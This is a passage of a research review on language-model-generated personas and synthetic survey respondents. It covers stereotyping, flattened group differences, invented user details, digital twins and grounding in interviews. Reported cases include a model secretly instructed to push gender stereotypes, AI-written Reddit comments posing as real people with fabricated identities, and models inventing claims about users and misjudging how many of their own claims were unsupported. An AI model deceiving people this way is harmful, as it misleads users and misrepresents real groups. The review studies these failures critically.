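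A simulation that shrinks the gap between groups but gets everything else right is still more accurate than giving every group the survey average. If real support is 55% in one group and 45% in the other, the survey average of 50% is off by 5 points for each group, while a simulation that halves the gap, with 52.5% and 47.5%, is off by only 2.5. The compressed topics in Ratto's results therefore can't explain why the models did worse than the survey average unless something else was also wrong, such as the order of the groups or the overall level of support. If a simulation halves the gap but puts total support at 60%, the groups get 62.5% and 57.5%, and the average error is 10 points, twice that of the survey average.

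The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models because the survey average takes its overall level from the survey, and a company that replaces its survey with a simulation no longer has that average. Shifting the simulated answers so that their total matched the survey's, and then comparing the gaps, would show whether the models' answers contain useful information about the groups. The comparison is the right one for a company that already has reliable totals but no breakdown by group, and adding the models' group answers would, on average, make that company's figures worse.

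### Why some gaps shrink

In Bordalo and colleagues' model, a stereotype exaggerates a difference between groups. If the real figures are 55% and 45% and θ, the strength of the distortion, is 1, people would believe that about 65% of one group and 35% of the other support the proposal, so a 10-point gap becomes one of 29 points. A larger θ widens the gap further, and the simulation's 80% and 20% would require a θ of about 3. No positive θ makes the gap smaller than it really is, so compression needs another explanation.

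A model may give the same standard answer regardless of which person it is simulating. Post-training concentrates a model's output on a few answers, as Parikh found with trees and condiments, and if the same happened with opinions, differences between groups would shrink. For example, if a model ignored the description of the person in eight answers out of ten and reproduced the group's real views in the other two, a real gap of 10 points between groups would shrink to 2.

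A model may also lack information about a real difference between groups. On certain questions, Ratto found that models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other parts of daily experience, while amplifying differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity. Reporting bias could produce this, because people write a lot about how educated and uneducated people supposedly think and much less about who had to wait for a doctor's appointment.

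When a US federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency has to answer the significant comments. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments from different kinds of stakeholders with comments that models wrote on their behalf. Telling a model whom to speak for had very little effect on what it wrote. People concentrated on a few provisions of a rule, but the models spread their claims almost evenly over all of them. The models agreed most with government and industry, which write in the same restrained official style. *DOCKET* suggests that a persona has less room to change what a model writes in this style than in answers to an ordinary survey question.

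Compression and exaggeration can also occur in the same survey because it asks different kinds of questions. According to *Necessary for What?* (2026), models preserve group differences in people's circumstances but flatten or reverse differences in their attitudes. Circumstances often follow closely from income, age and education, so a model can infer them from the label, whereas attitudes vary widely within every group. This result and Ratto's finding about access to services may both be correct, even though access is a circumstance, because a person's age and income predict whether they own a house better than they predict how hard it was to find a dentist.

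Reversed differences are harder to reconcile with the idea that stereotypes contain a kernel of truth. In simulated answers from six of the eleven models, people of Mexican origin were less likely than people of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American. The real respondents showed the opposite pattern. A reference method that learned from real answers reversed none of these differences, so the reversal can't have come from the surveys. *Necessary for What?* finds it consistent with associations that models learned from text. A reader who saw only the simulated result might well find it plausible, since it fits a simple idea of who values American ancestry.

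A weaker version of the stereotyping account is still possible. Models may exaggerate a difference when their training text contains a stereotype about it and give a standard answer when it does not, which would explain why the direction of the error changes with the topic. However, Ratto also found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. If they had all learned the same stereotype from similar text, their errors should agree more often.

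### Groups whose members all agree

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports several errors in simulated Korean citizens. On some questions, the personas were almost unanimous. The average difference between the personas and the real survey, calculated by demographic group, was 29 percentage points, and it was at least 21 points in every group.

The personas remained divided on one question, about the means of environmental policy. Their answers to it were the closest to the survey's, but the pattern across groups was still wrong. Only 32% of personas aged 60 and over chose a particular answer, the lowest share of any group. In the survey, 53% of people that age chose it, compared with 49% of people aged 19 to 29. The personas matched the survey on which of two groups was more favourable in 10 of 22 comparisons, while chance would give 11 on average.

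Flattening also occurs in open-ended answers, where there is no percentage to check. In the study that found models imitating outsiders, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers were less varied than answers from real members of each group. Raising the temperature reduced the problem but did not remove it. A higher temperature easily produces odd wording, but the answers can still all express the same opinion.

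The flattening has been attributed partly to training, which teaches a model to give a likely answer to each request. As with the hundred copies of Ingrid, a reader can see the fault only by reading the answers together.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models reproduced a group's answers much better when the prompt requested the whole distribution than when it requested one person's answer. Such a prompt could ask what percentage of retired secretaries would choose each option. The result agrees with the earlier finding that post-trained models can describe proportions they cannot reproduce one answer at a time. Requesting the distribution also makes personas unnecessary. However, it gives percentages for only one question, so a researcher who wants to know how answers to several questions are related would have to ask about every combination.

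### Relationships between traits

Researchers often care most about combinations of traits. A political scientist may want to know whether older people like a party less than younger people with the same income and education. The usual method is regression, which estimates how much people's answers change with each trait while holding the others constant.

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* tested ChatGPT as a substitute for survey respondents when it ran on GPT-3.5, so the results describe an older model. ChatGPT took on personas and rated its feelings towards social and political groups. The researchers compared these ratings with the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The average ratings looked very similar, but the synthetic answers varied less than the real ones, and the relationships between traits and ratings were even less accurate.

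That order of difficulty follows from the mathematics as well as from the model. An average can be correct when errors in different groups cancel, as in the 80% and 20% example. But those errors still distort the differences between groups, and a relationship between two traits depends on those differences. Each added trait also multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five age bands, four levels of education and four income bands make 160 groups, and a model would need to get the differences between them right.

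Drawing the profiles' demographic facts from a census doesn't solve this. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a set with the right mix of sex, age and region can still give biased results, because the people within each combination may answer differently from real ones. The invented simulation had this problem even though its profiles were split evenly between the two groups, as in the real population.

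### Detail that moves the answers

Builders often try to make profiles more realistic by adding detail. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li and colleagues tested how this affects simulated opinion. They compared profiles containing a few facts based on census data with versions to which a language model had added progressively more detail, ending with freely written descriptions. Models then answered opinion questions and voted in American presidential elections as these people.

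The more of a profile a model had written, the further left the simulated opinions moved. In the most extreme results for the 2024 election, the Democratic candidate won every state, but Kamala Harris actually lost 31 of the 50. The model-written descriptions were also more positive in tone than the plain lists of facts, like the flattering personas in the word-level studies of stereotyping.

Small tilts in individual details are enough to produce a landslide. Suppose that each detail a model adds is slightly more typical of Democrats than of Republicans, and raises the odds of a Democratic vote by 10%. A profile that starts at even odds would have odds of

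1.1¹⁰ = 2.6

after ten details, which is a 72% chance of voting Democratic. Nobody who read the profile would object to any of the ten. One might be a love of hiking and another a weekend job at a community garden. Real people have such interests too, but the model hands them out too often, and its answers then treat each one as evidence.

The demographic facts stayed the same throughout, so a check of age, sex and region would have found nothing wrong. Adding detail can therefore make profiles more believable but less accurate, and a builder who judged these profiles by how lifelike they seemed would choose the worse set. The result is limited evidence about stereotypes, because the shift to the left affected all kinds of people, whereas a stereotype about voters should push some groups left and others right.

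### Simulated shoppers who resembled real ones

The strongest favourable result comes from *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, a consumer research paper published in October 2025 by Maier, Aslak and colleagues from the consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. A Likert rating is a choice on a scale such as 1 ("definitely would not buy") to 5 ("definitely would buy"). The study used 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 responses from real people.

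When models gave a number directly, the ratings were unrealistic and bunched around the middle of the scale. Maier and colleagues instead had each simulated shopper write a short reply in words. Software then turned the reply into an embedding and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the reply was to a statement, the more probability that rating received. In simplified form,

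P(rating r) = (s_r − s_min) / Σ (s_j − s_min)

where s_r is the similarity to the statement for rating *r*, and s_min is the lowest of the five similarities. Suppose, with invented figures, that the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.50. Subtracting 0.30 from each gives 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.20. The probabilities are then 0%, 7%, 21%, 43% and 29%, and the average rating is 3.9.

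Human answers contain noise, so product ratings from a repeat of the same surveys would not match the original ratings perfectly. The estimated agreement between the two rounds sets a limit on how well any method can do, and the simulated ratings reached 90% of that limit. For example, if two rounds of human ratings correlated at 0.9, the simulated ratings would correlate with the human ones at 0.81. The distributions of simulated and human ratings were also similar, scoring above 0.85 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match.

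This is a substantial success. The company's survey results were probably not in the models' training text, so the models could not have just repeated them, as they might have done with Trump's approval rating. And a company choosing the most promising of several toothpastes needs only the ranking.

This result covers only the overall average and the total spread, however, and the simulation with 80% and 20% also passed both of those checks. Some of the spread comes from the method itself, which turns each reply into a distribution over several ratings, so even a hundred identical shoppers would appear to disagree. Maier and colleagues did compare some groups, and found that the simulated shoppers followed the real differences by age and income fairly well but did worse with other traits, including gender. When the prompts left out demographic information, the spread of ratings still looked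 realistic but the ranking of products became much less accurate, so the profiles evidently helped with the ranking.

A match can also come from the wording of the questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three recent models with much simpler programs that rely on how similar questions are in meaning, and the models didn't always do better. Someone who likes a product described as gentle will probably like another described as mild, and a program can predict this without representing any person. The comparison covered only a few specialised subjects in English, but a similar test would show how much of the toothpaste result requires simulated people.

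A less encouraging consumer study, by Steffen Jahn and colleagues, repeated a survey on plant-based alternatives to meat in three consecutive weeks. The researchers generated 21 synthetic versions with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and compared them with three samples of real people. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. A company that ran its simulation twice and got the same answer would therefore know that the simulation was stable, but not whether it matched real consumers.

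### Twins of particular people

The surveys above compare groups. A digital twin has to meet a stricter standard because it is supposed to answer as one particular person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested this in 19 preregistered studies, in which the researchers stated in advance what they would measure. Each twin had a real person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers compared the twins' new answers with those of their human counterparts on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

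The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was about 0.2, so one set of answers predicts about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variance in the other. Even a perfect twin would fall short of 1, because people don't always repeat their own answers, but 0.2 is still very low. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same model with no information about the person.

The researchers describe five distortions. The two most relevant here are that the twins relied on stereotypes and differed too little from one another. The twins also represented some kinds of people better than others, showed ideological bias, and behaved more rationally than their human counterparts. This excess rationality would be hard to see in a profile, because a simulated customer who reads every warning and compares every price seems believable, even though real customers often do neither.

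The twins drifted towards the stereotype despite having hundreds of individuating details, so this result can't be blamed on a sparse prompt, as it could be if a model stereotyped Ingrid from only her age and former job. Locksley's students stopped relying on a stereotype after reading a single relevant fact. The comparison isn't exact, because that fact bore directly on the question, while most of a person's 500 answers have nothing to do with hiring algorithms. Builders who use long interviews instead of questionnaires hope to supply more relevant details.

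In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, models at best tied with simple statistical methods on measures of individual accuracy, and usually did worse. The paper tested four such methods, all of which learn from real survey data. The simplest predicts the most common answer for everyone, and another looks up what people with the same demographic traits said. The models' estimates of a group's overall spread were reasonable by comparison. A designer who interviews one simulated user is therefore relying on individual prediction, which models do worst.

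### What a model adds to a real user

A chatbot that keeps a profile of a real user may use it to choose a gift or write a letter. Sun and colleagues built their test, MirageBench, around this use. A model received three facts from one of 150 profiles, each with 15 attributes. Unsupported claims averaged 42%, ranging from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B.

Most of the unsupported claims were plain inventions rather than stereotypes. On average, inventions made up 31.1% of all claims and stereotypes 10.5%, so removing every stereotype would still have left about three-quarters of the unsupported claims. The proportions varied by task.

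| Task | Stereotypes | Inventions | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Identify what stresses the user | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

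Models stereotyped most when describing a home. They gave a software engineer a modern, functional apartment because the job was the only clue they had. Letters of recommendation contained few stereotypes but the most invented details, because such letters need achievements and the models had only three facts about hobbies and pets. One model invented the claim that the person had "mentored junior colleagues".

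Details that a model invents can make synthetic users look alike even when those details have nothing to do with a group. For example, some models furnished apartments with warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants. If a model gives these to everyone, the homes in its profiles will differ less than real homes do, and a search for stereotypes will not reveal this.

Sun and colleagues divided the 150 profiles equally into stereotypical, counter-stereotypical and neutral ones. For example, a female nurse who enjoys yoga was stereotypical, and a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting was counter-stereotypical. Of the claims about stereotypical users, 44.8% were unsupported, compared with 37.0% for counter-stereotypical users. The rate was higher for stereotypical users in all 12 models, by 4.0 to 10.5 percentage points. When facts fit a familiar pattern, a model may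 fill in the rest of it, whereas teaching kindergarten and powerlifting don't suggest an obvious third trait.

Users who fit a stereotype can get more accurate profiles than users who don't, even when the model guesses more about them. A guess counts as unsupported even if it turns out to be true, and a guess based on a stereotype is more likely to be true of someone who fits it. Suppose, with invented error rates, that a model makes 100 claims about each user. If 20% of the 45 unsupported claims about the nurse are false, her profile has 9 false claims. If 40% of the 37 about the teacher are false, his has about 15.

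The users in MirageBench were invented. Of the 150 profiles, a language model wrote 72, and 70 came from an existing dataset. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, classified the 143,616 claims. One person checked 400 of them without seeing the model's decisions and agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported. The classification therefore seems sound, but real users reveal facts in a less orderly way, and many would reveal more than three facts.

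Models can distinguish inference from invention when a task requires it. In a separate task, Sun and colleagues had each model list what it could infer about a user and link every inference to evidence. The same judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of those claims wrong. The models were much less accurate when they reviewed their own finished letters and dating profiles. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as unsupported when the judge found 49%, while Kimi K2.5 classified 58% that way when the judge found 43%. Across the 12 models, those that classified fewer of their own claims as unsupported tended to make more unsupported claims, although with so few models this could be chance.

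A small pilot followed the profiles of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and the five models whose memories grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries from one round to the next. The models were prompted to keep earlier entries, so the growth is unsurprising. But they also kept entries that later messages contradicted. For example, GPT-5.5 noted an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept the note even after the user described, in the seventh, visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

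## Effects on designers, readers and the groups described

A stereotyped profile does harm when somebody acts on it or believes it. A team may design for the persona and neglect real users who differ from it, or a reader may form a false idea of a group. Researchers have observed parts of this process but have seldom traced a single profile to a harmed person.

### Designing for the persona

Suppose a bank designs a service for the first Ingrid, with paper forms and a telephone line, and doesn't check whether older people can read its app. In the invented figures used earlier, 65 of every 100 retired secretaries own a smartphone, so the bank has neglected most of the group it meant to help. If those women give up on the app, the bank's usage data will seem to confirm the persona.

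Turner and Turner cite an account of early word-processing software whose designers assumed that the secretaries using it were women who would always be beginners. This stereotype shaped the product, although it came from the designers' own assumptions and not from a written persona.

Personas can also leave people out because there are so few of them. Marsden and Pröbster (2019), in *Personas and Identity*, point out that a set usually contains fewer than ten, so a team that tries to make it representative will tend to drop minorities. If 5% of users belong to a group and a team draws eight personas at random, the chance that none of them belongs to it is

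0.95⁸ = 0.66

or about two in three. A language model that writes the most common trait nearly every time would miss the group even more often.

However, teams often ignore their personas. *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping* (Hill, Haag and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Erin Friess in which personas came up in only 2% of conversation about product decisions. Turner and Turner describe a project in which new technology and competition influenced the design far more than the personas did. They also cite studies of design meetings in which people invoked stereotyped users to defend features they already wanted. Teams may therefore use a stereotyped persona to justify a decision that it did not cause.

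Generated personas might have even less influence. Hill and colleagues report that the people who use a persona most are those who helped create it, and Amin and colleagues found that generative AI seems to reduce the human role in creating them. None of these researchers compared products built from stereotyped profiles with products built from accurate ones. It is reasonable to infer that generated stereotypes exclude users, but the researchers did not observe this.

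### Whether designers can avoid stereotypes

Turner and Turner argue that stereotyping in personas is "almost inevitable". Stereotypes come to mind easily and save effort, so a designer who pictures the kind of person who will use a product has probably already adopted one. A persona based on that stereotype lacks the detail it was supposed to supply.

Turner and Turner's own evidence comes from two classes of design students. When 42 men had to design an iPhone app for women, almost all of them described an attractive, successful and sociable user in her mid-twenties. Turner and Turner call these users idealised counterparts of the designers. The next year's class could choose the user's gender and produced the mostly male iPhone users described earlier, who were also typically young, busy and sociable.

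The students seem to have been describing themselves, or the women they would like to meet, as much as any stereotype. They also worked mainly from imagination, and Turner and Turner cite a survey of persona types suggesting that stereotypes are more evident in personas based on intuition than in those based on user data. The results are therefore weak evidence that stereotyping is inevitable even after careful research. They are more relevant to a persona generated from a one-line prompt, because it isn't based on research either.

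Colleagues can give designers who lack data another reason to use stereotypes. Two members of Hill's team, Nicola Marsden and Maren Haag, had studied how usability experts justify personas to their colleagues. Their findings suggested that software developers accept a persona only if it has data behind it or matches a mainstream stereotype.

Marsden and Pröbster describe three attitudes among researchers. Some assume that good data keep stereotypes out of a persona, some accept stereotypes as unavoidable or even useful, and others, including Marsden and Pröbster, try to prevent them. They argue that an oversimplified persona gives designers a false sense of understanding, because it seems authentic when it matches the picture they already have. Their own study, which interviewed nine women working in technology, did not test whether readers react this way.

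### Testing a persona built on gender differences

Hill and colleagues tested whether personas can represent a gender difference without encouraging stereotypes. They used GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some genders. It describes each persona by five traits that research has linked to gender, including confidence with computers and willingness to experiment with unfamiliar features. Abby has traits that are more common among women, and Tim has those most common among men. Two other personas, Patricia and Patrick, have identical traits, to make the point that gender does not determine them.

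The researchers showed Abby to 86 people in Germany and the United States, most of them students. Forty-two saw a profile with one photograph, of a young white woman, and the other 44 saw the same text with four photographs of different people, including men. Some participants also used Abby to evaluate a word processor. Everyone then rated her on scales from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared her scores with published averages for women and men.

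| Trait | Abby | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionally masculine traits | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Traditionally feminine traits | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Warmth | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Competence | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Hill and colleagues conclude that participants saw Abby as neither typically feminine nor typically masculine. The scores in the first two rows support this, but the other two are less reassuring. Abby's warmth score is exactly halfway between the averages for women and men, while her competence score is much closer to the women's average, which is lower than the men's. The profile could also have affected the scores. For instance, the masculine scale includes willingness to take risks, and Abby's description says she avoids them.

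Giving the same text to other readers under a man's name would show how much Abby's gender contributed. An earlier study of the GenderMag personas found that readers thought the characters with masculine habits were more competent, although the writers had made all the characters equally competent.

The extra photographs made no clear difference to the ratings. Participants looked at the pictures for only about two seconds out of more than two minutes. Hill and colleagues do report one effect. When they asked participants to name friends who were unlike Abby, women made up 37% of the friends named by those who saw four photographs, compared with 26% for one photograph. They give a *p*-value of 0.001, but this does not fit the published standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.33. With 44 and 42 people, the standard error of the difference is

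√(0.45²/44 + 0.33²/42) = 0.085

and a difference of 0.11 would then have a *p*-value of about 0.2. The study therefore provides little evidence that several faces on one profile broaden readers' idea of whom it represents.

### Personas with the same story and different faces

In *Demographics do not matter?* (2025), Kaate, Salminen and colleagues studied 64 professional designers from the United States, India, South Korea and Mexico. The designers watched two videos of generated personas who wanted to stop buying on impulse. After each video, they proposed a digital tool to help and rated the persona on nine qualities, such as trust, realism and empathy. None of the ratings was significantly related to whether the designer and the persona shared an ethnicity, a gender or both.

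Kaate and colleagues take this as a sign that demographic details in personas lead to less stereotyping than people have assumed. The experiment cannot support that conclusion, because it did not vary how stereotyped the personas were. The researchers used one script for all the women and one for all the men, changing the names and translating where necessary. They left the designers' proposals for later analysis, so the results cover impressions but not designs. They calculated that they could have detected only large effects.

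The designers' comments are more informative about stereotypes. An American man assumed he was better off than the Indian persona he had watched. An Indian man thought one persona, made Indian by changing only the face and name, was very rare because most 34-year-old women in India are married and have families.

### The case for a quick, memorable persona

Defenders of stereotyped personas argue that a busy team needs something it can understand and remember quickly. Experiments support part of this claim. In 1994 Neil Macrae, Alan Milne and Galen Bodenhausen had participants memorise lists of traits, each describing one person, while listening to a recording about Indonesia. Some participants also saw a label for each person, such as "doctor" or "artist", that made half of the traits stereotypical. They remembered about twice as many of those traits as participants who saw no labels, and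 learned more from the recording.

The benefit was mainly for traits that participants could have guessed from the label, which are the least useful traits to include in a persona. Unexpected details can also be memorable. In 1979 Reid Hastie and Purohit Kumar found that people were especially good at recalling behaviour that contradicted their impression of someone's personality. A designer with time to read may therefore remember the second Ingrid's rowing club better than the first Ingrid's roses.

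The defence also rests on accuracy. The students' iPhone users were close to the real market in gender, as reported earlier, and 87% of them were aged 18 to 44, the range that contained most real users. But this broad match doesn't show whether the students knew what those users needed.

GenderMag is a better example of a useful generalisation. Teams at three American companies used it to evaluate their own software and found problems in 25% of the features they examined. In Hill and colleagues' sessions, participants mentioned the persona Abby in 34% of their conversational turns, compared with 10% in an earlier study of other personas. The 25% is based on the teams' judgment, not user tests, but it suggests that a persona based on group differences can draw designers' attention to people they overlook.

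Unlike Ingrid's roses, Abby's habits come from research and affect how she uses software. The success of GenderMag therefore supports including documented differences that matter for the product, but not adding stereotyped hobbies for colour.

### From a biased assistant to a stereotyped recommendation

The most direct evidence that generated stereotypes affect people's decisions comes from a writing experiment. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for an invented student described in a short biography. Each biography had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns.

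Some participants wrote without AI, while others had to consult a language model at least three times. The researchers had instructed the model to ignore gender stereotypes for one group and to follow them without disclosing it for another. They then checked whether each recommended job matched the stereotype for the person's gender, counting a job as male or female if more than 60% of American workers in it were of that gender. They also measured the share of sentences that described the person as independent or ambitious.

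| Help with writing | Plans with a stereotyped job | Ambitious sentences about men | Ambitious sentences about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 75% | 63% |
| Neutral model | 39% | 68% | 64% |
| Biased model | 71% | 72% | 48% |

The biased model changed what students wrote about women much more than what they wrote about men. With it, they recommended typically female jobs for 70% of the women, compared with 15% with the neutral model. None of the students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual about its suggestions.

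The neutral model's users may still have had stereotypes despite its low figure. They recommended typically male jobs for 62% of the men and 60% of the women, and this measure does not count recommending a typically male job for a woman as stereotyped. The difference between the neutral model and no help could also easily be due to chance.

This is close to what happens when a team reads a generated profile and recommends a product feature. But the researchers had told the model to stereotype, so it was far more biased than an ordinary one. Students may also have copied its suggestions without believing them. The experiment shows that a model's stereotypes can end up in people's recommendations, which is enough to affect the person the recommendation is about, but it doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

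Removing the bias from the model may not be enough. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé III had people write stories while a model suggested the next words. Some versions suggested characters who fitted gender stereotypes, such as a male doctor, and others suggested the opposite. The writers evidently brought stereotypes of their own, since according to Hossain and colleagues the stories still tended towards stereotypes when the suggestions went against them.

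### Whether readers' beliefs change

Other research has measured beliefs, but not with user profiles. Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues found that searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened people's gender biases about those jobs and affected their hiring preferences. In 2026 Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues reported that writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's attitudes on social issues in the direction of its bias, and that most participants did not realise it. These results make it plausible that stereotyped profiles change what readers believe, but the evidence is indirect. The image searches showed people many examples at once, and the writing study measured attitudes to issues rather than beliefs about what a group is like.

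Generated text can also reduce prejudice. *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) describes experiments on attitudes to opioid addiction. Participants read answers to questions about addiction without knowing whether GPT-4 or people had written them. Some read them once and others every day for two weeks. Reading the model's answers could reduce stigma, so the effect on readers depends on what the text contains.

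Telling readers that a machine wrote the text may do little to protect them from its stereotypes. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers how much they agreed with statements about men and women. Half of the statements were stereotypes taken from Google's search suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The other half were accurate statements written by people, such as that women hold fewer positions of power.

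Participants' median rating of the stereotypes was neutral (3 on a five-point scale), whether or not the researchers had warned them that AI had produced some of the statements. The warning made people spend about 0.3 seconds longer on the accurate statements, but it was weak because it did not identify which statements came from AI. A label on a particular profile might have more effect.

None of these experiments measured what people believed about a group after reading stereotyped user profiles of its members. A test could have some participants read ten profiles like the first Ingrid's and others read ten varied ones. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 retired secretaries own a smartphone, and would do so again a few weeks later. The answers would show whether a design team's personas affect how its members see people outside work.

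### Harm from flattering stereotypes

Generated personas usually flatter the people they describe, so the effects of positive stereotypes matter more here than those of negative ones. In *Positive Stereotypes Are Pervasive and Powerful* (2015), the psychologists Alexander Czopp, Aaron Kay and Sapna Cheryan reviewed research on positive stereotypes, such as the beliefs that Asian Americans are good at maths and that women are nurturing. They argue that these beliefs can do harm partly because people rarely recognise them as prejudice and so seldom object.

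Kay and colleagues tested this in 2013 by exposing people to the claim that Black people are superior athletes. Participants were less suspicious of this claim than of negative ones, yet it made them more likely to think that differences between racial groups are biological and to apply negative stereotypes to Black people. This is evidence that a flattering portrayal can change readers' beliefs for the worse, but the experiments used a direct claim about a group. A persona describes one person, so a reader would have to generalise from one resilient woman to the whole group.

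Positive stereotypes can also be unpleasant for the people they describe. In experiments by John Oliver Siy and Cheryan, also from 2013, women and US-born Asian Americans heard a partner express a positive stereotype about their group. They thought less of the partner and felt worse than participants who heard no stereotype, largely because they felt that the partner was not seeing them as individuals. People who find their group described this way in a company's personas might react similarly, but the experiments did not test reactions to personas.

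People can feel warmly toward a group and still exclude its members. Wu and colleagues cite research in which people described children with Down syndrome as affectionate and cheerful but hesitated to have them in mainstream classrooms. A persona who is always cheerful would do nothing to correct that hesitation, and it could lead a designer to overlook frustration, which is one of the most useful things to know about a user.

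### False members of real groups

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, announced that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run an experiment there. Over several months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. Some were written as if by someone with a particular personal history, such as a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

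In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying the risks had been small, but the researchers decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews of such studies.

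In this case people were actually deceived, because they had argued with, and sometimes confided in, someone who did not exist. The damage to the groups is harder to measure. A reader who believed the invented Black man was left with false evidence about what Black Americans think, and real Black Americans had no chance to correct it.

That identity also went against stereotype, since many readers would expect a Black man to support the movement. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suggested that AI had written the comments. A description can therefore pass as a real person's without following the stereotype of the group, though this evidence is weaker than it seems because the forum's rules forbid users from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith.

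An unexpected identity may even have helped to persuade people. In 1978 Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that speakers were more convincing when they took a position their background did not predict, because listeners assumed the facts had led the speakers to it. The researchers who ran the Reddit experiment did not report success rates for each claimed identity, so their results cannot show whether this happened there.

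## Ways to make profiles less stereotyped, and their effect on realism

A model relies on stereotypes partly because it has few facts about the person it describes. Builders can supply facts from real people, change the wording of the request, or retrain the model on real answers. Only some of the experiments also tested whether readers still found the people described believable.

### Interviews with real people

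In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked fixed questions, such as a request for the person's life story, and follow-up questions it generated from the answers. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), a personality test and several economic games, and did them all again two weeks later.

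To simulate a person, the researchers put the interview transcript into a prompt and asked a model to answer as that person. They first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, which produced these results:

| Information in the prompt | Survey answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| A short self-description by the person | 59.7% |
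| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |

Giving everyone the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3% of answers, so demographic facts added almost nothing, and neither did a paragraph in the person's own words. Participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers after two weeks, and researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure. The interview simulations then score 87%, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%.

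Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by checking whether each simulation agreed more with the real person or with a second simulation that had only the person's age, gender, race and politics. Simulations built from self-descriptions agreed more with the demographic simulation, by 15.6 percentage points. Those built from interviews and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

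The combined information improved the whole set of answers too. Where *d* is the result with demographic facts only, the share of an error that the extra information removes is

share removed = (new result − d) / (real result − d)

When profiles contained only demographic facts, the simulated answers had 70% of the standard deviation of real answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%, which removed 57% of the shortfall. The extra information also removed about 60% of the excess correlation between attitudes. It did not make behavior in the economic games more realistic, as the simulated people remained more rational than the real ones.

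Later tests were less favourable. The digital twins in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They scored 0.748 for closeness to their human counterparts, on a scale where 1 means identical answers. Simulations with only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The additional answers did raise the average correlation with the real people, from 0.145 to 0.197.

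The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Park and colleagues predicted general attitudes from interviews that covered many of the same topics. They estimated that about one question in ten was answered directly in the interviews and that the answers to another four in ten could be inferred. The twins had to react to unfamiliar things, such as hiring algorithms.

Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, tried the method on product design. They interviewed 51 office workers about how they handle documents, then had the workers and simulations of them rate four proposed AI tools. The simulations approximated the distribution of the workers' ratings but did not reliably match each worker's own ratings. A company could use such results to decide which tool to develop further, but not to find out which workers would want it.

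There is a little evidence on how convincing these simulations are. *Data-grounded empathy* describes an agent that draws on interviews, online discussions and other material from service workers. In a test with 22 participants, its interview answers were indistinguishable from those of real people. Like Schuller and colleagues' test with 11 participants, this one was so small that it could easily have missed a real difference.

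### Traits drawn from population data

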